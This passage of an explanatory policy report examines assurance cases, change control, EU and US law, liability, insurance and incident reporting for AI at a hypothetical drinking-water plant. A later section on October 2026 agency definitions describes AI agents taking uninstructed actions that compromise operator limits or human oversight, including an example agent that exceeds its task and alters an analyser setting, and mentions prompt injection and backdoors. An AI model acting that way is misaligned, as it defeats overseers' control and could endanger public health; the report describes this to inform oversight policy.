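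Surve and colleagues also tried to show how immature practices can be even when they pass an audit. They broke the standard into 159 questions and scored the maturity of each practice at an invented operator of self-driving vehicles. The company conformed on 89.9 percent of the audit items, but only 34.3 percent of those reached the "High-assurance" category. Other reasonable scoring methods put that share between 22.4 and 46.2 percent. Because the company and its records are synthetic, these figures illustrate the gap but don't measure it in real firms.

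Regulators have withdrawn permission from a deployed AI system in a safety-critical role. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Surve and colleagues report that the taxi had lost track of the pedestrian's location and that remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators also criticised how Cruise communicated and reported the incident. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city.

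The Cruise car did the damage while carrying out a response meant to be safe. Pulling over after a collision is sensible if nobody is under the car, so an assurance case should include that condition as a claim, with evidence that the car can check it. For the waterworks' trip, the case should claim that staff can restore dosing before the reservoir runs out.

### When a change reopens the case

An assessor approves a particular system in particular conditions, and both will change. Reassessing the whole assurance case after every software patch would discourage patching, but without any reassessment the approval would eventually no longer cover the system in use. The links between claims and evidence show how much reassessment a change requires.

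| Change at the waterworks | What the operator has to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Security patch for the office mail server | Usually nothing in this case |
| Dosing model retrained on another year of records | The claims about the model and its installation |
| New sensor for the trip | Its failure rate and its independence from the model |
| New filters that alter the chlorine demand | The model, the safety controller and the stated range of demand |
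| The model also starts to control a second chemical | The top claim, and so the entire case |

An assessor can agree in advance to the procedure for changes that an operator can foresee. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

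The waterworks could have a similar plan for retraining. It would cover a new version only if that version used the same four inputs and no others, never underestimated the demand by more than 0.8 mg/L on the laboratory reference tests, and passed the usual trial period without control of the pump.

The plan should require comparing each version with both the previous version and the one the assessor approved. Otherwise, five updates that each lower the dose by 0.2 mg/L could all pass as minor, although together they lower it by 1.0 mg/L, the entire normal residual.

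Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft from the company Wybe Labs, build a whole scheme on this kind of comparison. The approved baseline is a region B that includes the system's behaviour and the conditions of its certification. If S(t) is the observed state at time t, the deviation is

Δ(t) = the distance from S(t) to the nearest point of B

Δ is zero inside the region, and a deviation beyond an agreed margin triggers a planned response. Eide and Holt admit that nobody can measure Δ as a single number, so the operator monitors substitutes. At the waterworks, these could be the model's hash, its errors measured against hand samples, and the river's cloudiness and chlorine demand.

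Eide and Holt's most useful distinction is between a change in the system and a change in its surroundings. If the model starts making larger errors, the operator should restrict or suspend it. If new farms upstream slowly push the demand up to 2.7 mg/L, the model may be behaving as before, but the approval no longer covers the river's conditions. Eide and Holt would respond to such gradual drift by recertifying the system, without reducing its authority. That seems too relaxed for drinking water, because a review could take months. The safety controller could run the plant in the meantime, since its dose of 3.5 mg/L would still leave 0.8 mg/L at this demand.

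Eide and Holt also warn against letting one bad reading permanently lower a system's rating. A sensor that takes 105,000 readings a year and glitches once in 10,000 would produce about ten false alarms annually, and the rating could only go down. They propose setting a bad result aside until a second observation or an investigation confirms it, then adding each confirmed failure to the tests for the next certification. The scheme has not been trialled, so its thresholds would need testing at a real plant.

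*Assurance 2.0* calls for continuous, incremental assurance, in which the case develops along with the system. Software could connect each claim to current data and mark it as doubtful when an assumption, such as the limit on demand, is close to failing. It would detect only problems that somebody had thought to monitor. For example, if a technician rewired the trip to the model's analyser, the displayed data would stay the same as long as the analyser worked.

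Someone also needs the authority to act when a claim in the assurance case is in doubt. Thapa and colleagues observe that responsibility for approving updates, switching to a fallback and dealing with the vendor is often unclear in infrastructure companies. The case should therefore name the person who can take the model out of service, and a deputy for nights. An independent assessor can't review daily changes, but can approve the rules for making them and inspect a random sample of them at each visit. The operator should keep a dated copy of the case from every visit, so that investigators can tell after an incident what the assessor had approved and what changed later.

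## Laws, procurement and incident reporting

The managers of the hypothetical waterworks chose to write an assurance case and hire an assessor. In most countries, a neighbouring town could install the same dosing model without doing either and break no law about AI. Governments, buyers and insurers can push that town to do more. Their methods differ in whom they bind and in whether anyone examines the evidence before the model is used to treat drinking water.

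| Method | Whom it binds | Evidence it demands | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Whatever the operator chooses to keep | The operator | Nothing directly, though a court may use the guidance to judge whether the operator took reasonable care |
| Procurement terms | The supplier that signs | Test results, component lists, notice of faults | The buyer or its auditor | Damages or a lost contract |
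| Mandatory standard | Every company in a stated class | Records that show conformity | The company, an outside assessor or a regulator | Fines or withdrawal of the product |
| Licence | Anyone who wants to carry out the activity | A safety argument before operation starts | A regulator | No permission, or loss of it |
| Prohibition | Everyone within its scope | Proof that the use is absent | Inspectors | Fines or an order to stop |
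| Liability | Whoever a court holds responsible | Evidence gathered after the harm | A court | Compensation |
| Insurance | The policyholder | Questionnaires, sometimes inspections | The insurer | A higher premium or an unpaid claim |

Licensing works better for a few dozen nuclear reactors than for 10,000 waterworks. If an engineer needs four weeks to review one plant's dosing model, reviewing all 10,000 would occupy about 870 engineers for a year, and most plants would have retrained their models before the reviews ended.

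A prohibition is easier to enforce. CISA and its partners only advise against using language models for safety decisions, but a regulator could prohibit plants from using them to control dosing equipment. An inspector could check a small plant for compliance in an hour. The rule would not cover a technician who follows a chatbot's advice, and it would block later systems even if they were safer than the equipment they replaced.

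### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act makes safety evidence compulsory for "high-risk" systems. Under point 2 of its Annex III, these include AI that its provider intends as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals give water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as examples of such components. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. AI in trains and aircraft can also be high-risk through the laws on those products.

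The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, but not if it is intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists an exception in the rules for AI inside regulated products, where an optimiser still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

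| AI system at a European waterworks | Likely position under point 2 |
|---|---|
| Model that stops the pump during an overdose | High-risk, because its purpose is to protect health |
| Dosing model | Probably high-risk, but open to dispute |
| Model that looks for intruders on the plant's network | Outside, because its purpose is cybersecurity |
| Office language model that summarises bulletins | Outside, because it only assists its users |

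The supplier of a dosing model could describe its purpose as saving chlorine, which sounds like optimisation. That would be hard to defend, because the plant adds chlorine to protect health and an underdose can make people ill. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) might help the supplier, because they exclude systems that do not themselves perform a direct protective function, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. On a narrow reading, the trip and the safety controller that guard the model perform this function, while the model only runs the process. A careful supplier would treat the model as high-risk until the Commission or a court settles the point.

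McCann FitzGerald explains that the Commission also separates safety components from cybersecurity components, so AI used solely for cybersecurity falls outside the infrastructure category. This spares ordinary security software a heavy burden, but some security tools act on plant equipment. If an intrusion detector wrongly shuts down the chlorine dosing controller, the town's water goes unchlorinated, just as it would if the dosing model had failed.

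### What providers must show, and to whom

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the systems resilient to errors and faults, possibly with backups or fail-safe plans, and address threats such as poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Other articles cover risk management, training data, logs and human oversight.

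These requirements address the waterworks' problems much better than IEC 62443 does, because they cover bad outputs as well as intruders. But Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, so a supplier could report a small average error for a model whose output is very accurate on ordinary days but 0.9 mg/L too low in a storm.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure assess their own systems without review by an outside body. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. IEC 61508 requires an independent assessor even at SIL 1, so a simple safety trip could get more independent scrutiny than the neural network it guards. The Commission can later require outside assessment for this category.

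National authorities can inspect a system once it is on the market. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a small supplier with a turnover of €20 million risks a fine of at most €600,000.

The hypothetical waterworks trains its own model, so under the Act it would probably be both the provider and the user. The engineer who trained the model might then also assess it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in service, the Act exempts changes the provider specified in the first assessment, much as the FDA's change control plans do for medical devices. It is less clear how this exemption applies to a model that engineers retrain offline three times a year.

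### A law that is waiting for its standards

The high-risk rules for infrastructure do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A system already in service when the rules for it start generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

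One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into specific requirements. If a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the part of the law that the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Like ISO/IEC 42001, a quality management standard covers a company's procedures, so it doesn't specify how accurate a dosing model has to be.

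The committees that write the remaining standards will in effect decide how much accuracy and robustness is enough, so outsiders have reason to ask how they decide. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

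### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Two other EU laws deal with security. NIS2, a 2022 directive, applies to operators in sectors such as energy, transport and drinking water, mostly those with at least 50 employees. They must manage risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers, and their senior managers must approve the measures they take. After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The largest operators face fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of turnover, and national law can set a higher maximum.

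The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks to design products securely, fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates. Under the Act, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting starting on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI product that meets the Act's essential security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but the manufacturer still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

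At a European waterworks, NIS2 would help protect the link between the analyser and the controller, and the Cyber Resilience Act would require the pump vendor to fix a flaw in its software. Neither law would protect against the storm. Companies also have to work out how the laws fit together. Andres Ojaver, a legal consultant, told a conference in Baku that having to align the AI Act with the other two laws makes it harder to put into practice, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

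### The United States and Australia

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. NIST's profiles and the CISA guidance on AI in OT are voluntary, and binding rules apply to individual sectors. Grid companies must follow the NERC CIP rules. Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their resilience every five years, including risks to their electronic and automated systems. They certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done the assessment but do not submit it, so the EPA cannot tell from the certificate whether it covered an AI model used for chemical dosing.

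In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, two water industry associations joined them, and a court suspended the policy. The EPA withdrew it that October.

US law is stricter about the water itself. The chlorine limits apply whether a neural network, a fixed formula or a technician sets the dose. Limits on outcomes don't require a definition of AI and don't go out of date when the technology changes, but a plant violates them only after it has produced water outside the limits.

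Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act imposes a broader duty. According to a commentary from about 2024 by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, operators must have a risk management programme for hazards that pose a "material risk" to their assets, and must minimise or eliminate these risks as far as reasonably practicable. For the cyber part, they must comply with one of several listed frameworks. The firm mentions no duty specific to AI, but thought that reforms might add NIST's AI risk framework or an equivalent.

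A general duty can cover a new failure without naming it. If a dosing model could leave a town's water undisinfected, that is a material risk whether the cause is an intruder or a storm. But the operator is the first to judge what is reasonably practicable, and an operator that doesn't understand its model may judge badly.

### Laws for frontier developers

Several US states regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Examples include Illinois's audit law and laws in California and New York. These laws impose duties on the developers, so a water utility is not covered just because it uses a model.

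A utility that trains its own small model is far outside too. California's law starts at 10²⁶ training operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each record, so a dosing model with 13,000 parameters that goes through two million records 100 times needs

6 × 13,000 × 2,000,000 × 100 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ operations

That is about six trillion times below the threshold.

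The utility may benefit indirectly if its office language model comes from a regulated developer. An auditor could find, for instance, that the developer contains its agents poorly, but is unlikely to test the model's advice about correcting a chlorine analyser. European enforcement also starts with developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents happened and where the EU was affected.

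### Writing safety into a contract

A utility can require evidence from vendors in its contracts without waiting for a law. CyberScoop reports that the joint OT guidance encourages operators to demand that vendors disclose how they embed AI in their products, including through software or AI bills of materials. After an incident, the vendor may hold the technical records that investigators need. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notices and commitments to preserve evidence.

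The waterworks' contract for a bought model could require the supplier to:

- provide results for every release on the town's laboratory reference cases, with underdoses and overdoses listed separately;
- report within 24 hours any fault at another customer's plant that could affect dosing;
- keep old model versions and logs for several years and hand them over after an incident;
- let an assessor of the town's choice test the model, in a sealed environment if the supplier wants to keep it secret.

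A town that pays $20,000 a year probably can't get these terms from a large vendor. Two hundred such towns buying together would spend $4 million a year and might get them. Even then, the remedy is usually money, up to a limit set in the contract. If the limit is one town's annual fee, it would cover 0.2 percent of an outbreak that costs $10 million.

### Liability and insurance

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If an AI system at a waterworks made people ill, they would have to prove that the system was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. A court may presume a defect if the supplier refuses to disclose evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive,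 so the waterworks would have to rely on its contract.

Liability gives suppliers a reason to prevent disasters, but a weaker one when causes are hard to trace. A few dozen stomach illnesses after a storm may never be traced to a water plant's dosing model. A supplier with €5 million in assets also has little financial reason to care whether its model could cause €50 million or €500 million in harm.

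Insurers can require safeguards before anything goes wrong. Suppose a bad failure costs $10 million in the earlier example of 200 towns, each with a 1 percent chance of one per year. The expected loss is $100,000 per town per year. An insurer covering all the towns pays about $20 million in a typical year if their models are unrelated, but $2 billion in one year out of a hundred if they all use the same model. The insurer would have good reason to offer lower premiums for staged updates, independent trips and a mix of suppliers.

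The insurer needs failure records to set those premiums sensibly, but hardly any exist for AI in plants, so it may exclude the risk instead. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Such an exclusion could affect a claim about the office language model's advice, but probably not one about the dosing model, which only predicts a number.

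### Harm without an intruder

Reporting rules could produce these records, but the rules for cyber incidents leave out many AI failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the NIST workshop in May 2026, gives a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises "without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, a connected system or their information. What happened on the morning of the storm would fall outside this definition, because the dosing model had authority to set the pump, its data was intact and it was running normally. A 2022 US law, which directs CISA to require reports of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, uses a similar definition.

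Raunak and Cihon put such failures in a second category, AI-induced incidents, in which the use or malfunction of AI causes harm. Their examples include false statements by language models and operational failures in critical infrastructure.

NIS2's definition of an incident does not require an attacker, so a server crash can count. The definition does require compromised data or services, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that runs without technical faults but chooses the wrong dose. A companion directive on critical entities covers any event that significantly disrupts an essential service, but only for operators that national governments have designated.

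The AI Act's own reporting rule fits the storm better. When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its provider must report it to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died and 2 if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Forty minutes of weak chlorine that made nobody ill would not count as a serious incident. The Act narrows this duty for providers who already have an equivalent one under other EU laws.

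US drinking-water rules would require a report in that case. A plant like the invented one must notify the state by the end of the next business day if the chlorine residual entering the distribution system falls below 0.2 mg/L at any time. The notice is about chlorine and need not mention a model, so another town with the same model would learn nothing from it.

NIST plans to fill part of this gap. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) points out that NIST's main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, is for cybersecurity incidents. According to MeriTalk, NIST's Internal Report 8621 describes a planned revision of the guide. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. Part B, which NIST is only considering, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm, including the storm and the faulty analyser. The plan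 sets no deadlines.

Investigators will need different records for different kinds of AI. ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. This is a serious problem with language models, but an engineer can reproduce a bad decision by the dosing model exactly, given the installed version and its four logged inputs. A Senate bill from Edward Markey would create a five-member federal board to investigate major incidents, without power to regulate.

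### The October 2026 definitions

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. ExecutiveGov describes them as guidance for frontier developers, though they may also apply to companies that deploy agents. The lawyer Frances Green explains the new definitions in the National Law Review. In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. A near-miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

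An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed. Their examples of control incidents include moving physical actuators in unauthorised ways, so the term can apply to a plant, but it would still leave out most of the waterworks' failures.

| Event at the waterworks | Cybersecurity incident | SI control incident | Low-chlorine notice to the state |
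|---|---|---|---|
| A storm makes the model underdose | No | No | Yes, below 0.2 mg/L |
| An intruder holds the analyser reading at 3 mg/L | Yes | No | Only if another measurement reveals the true level |
| Someone plants false records in the historian | Yes, if the edits were unauthorised | No | Yes, once the outlet reading is too low |
| A technician follows the false bulletin | Doubtful | No | Only if another measurement reveals the true level |
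| An agent exceeds its task and alters the analyser's setting | Possibly | Yes | Only if another measurement reveals the true level |

Under the reporting practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. After meeting their legal duties, developers should also voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. Green expects the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires, so they may affect companies that never train an agent.

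In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are for the organisations whose agents cause the damage, not for the victims. Of roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half reached an outside party. By this account, OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days later. Mitiga sells security services, but the objection to such delays is fair. A waterworks that learned of a changed setting after 84 days would have made about 24,000 dosing decisions with it.

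Reports of near-misses at working plants would be especially valuable. If the dosing model proposes one dangerous overdose per decade in each town, one town learns very little from its own log. Two hundred towns using the same model would together see about 20 a year, perhaps enough to notice that most happen in the same kind of weather.

### The OT Cyber Coalition's proposals and the smallest utilities

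The OT Cyber Coalition argues in its November 2026 report that operational resilience should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover baseline cybersecurity, AI-based defences for OT and resilience during disruption. The coalition's founding members include Claroty, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable, which sell security products for industrial systems and so have a commercial interest in the recommendations. The work on resilience is probably the most useful part, because manual fallback helps whatever the cause of a disruption.

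In October the coalition had also urged CISA to issue a binding directive on OT in federal civilian agencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. Such directives do not bind private or local operators, though the coalition thinks one would show what the government regards as good practice. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo warned that the proposal does not include fixing the weaknesses that an inventory reveals.

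Small utilities often cannot pay for independent assessments. If assessing a dosing system costs $50,000, a city with 500,000 households pays ten cents per household, while a town with 1,000 pays $50. Senator Tom Cotton described the general problem in a letter to the Treasury, writing that "those who carry the greatest risk are least able to manage it." FedScoop's *Tom Cotton prods Treasury for tax code tweaks to modernize OT* reports that he wants the tax code to count security software for industrial controls as research and to treat monitoring contracts with utilities as services instead of equipment leases. A town-owned utility generally pays no federal income tax, so it would benefit only if its supplier passed on the saving.

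Direct help for poorer operators seems more promising. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, recommends programmes that give them money, training data and skilled staff. Sharing an assessment would also save money. If 200 towns using the same model split the cost of a thorough $400,000 assessment, each would pay $2,000. Each town would still need somebody to check its own river, tank and trip wiring, but that might take only a day or two.

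### The dispute over new mandates

Opponents of new mandates can point to the EU, where lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024, before the standards existed, and suppliers still don't know exactly what Article 15 will require in 2027. During the negotiations over the Omnibus, some opponents also argued that sector laws already governed products such as medical devices well enough, and that adding the AI Act would create "double regulation", according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Update*. A mandate could also reduce safety if its cost made a town keep an old controller that performs worse than a well-guarded model.

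Voluntary adoption has been uneven. In its voluntary performance goals, CISA describes "significant inconsistency" in security practices across infrastructure sectors. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9 percent of survey respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. Nozomi sells products for this market and co-sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves caution. Still, mapping those decisions requires no new technology, and a company that hasn't done it can't know which of its models need a safety controller.

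Mandates seem to influence budgets. In a survey of 600 security professionals in British infrastructure, 35 percent named regulation as the main driver of security spending, up from 26 percent in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*. The survey also found organisations failing to implement the rules. American federal agencies had until September 2024 to list their networked OT and similar devices, but in 2026 auditors found that only seven of the 22 they reviewed had fully met the requirements, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A town with one employee is unlikely to manage a long compliance file if most of those agencies could not complete an inventory.

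The case for a mandate is therefore strongest when the rule is short and applies according to the model's level of authority. Where a model acts automatically and an error could injure people, a regulator could require the plant to keep an independent safeguard for each direction of error, test each safeguard every year and report every time one activates. The invented waterworks would have to keep both its trip and its safety controller, and a neighbour with only a trip would have to add protection against underdoses. The rule would not cover the false bulletin, because the office language model has only advisory authority, so the plant would still depend on its own change control for the analyser.
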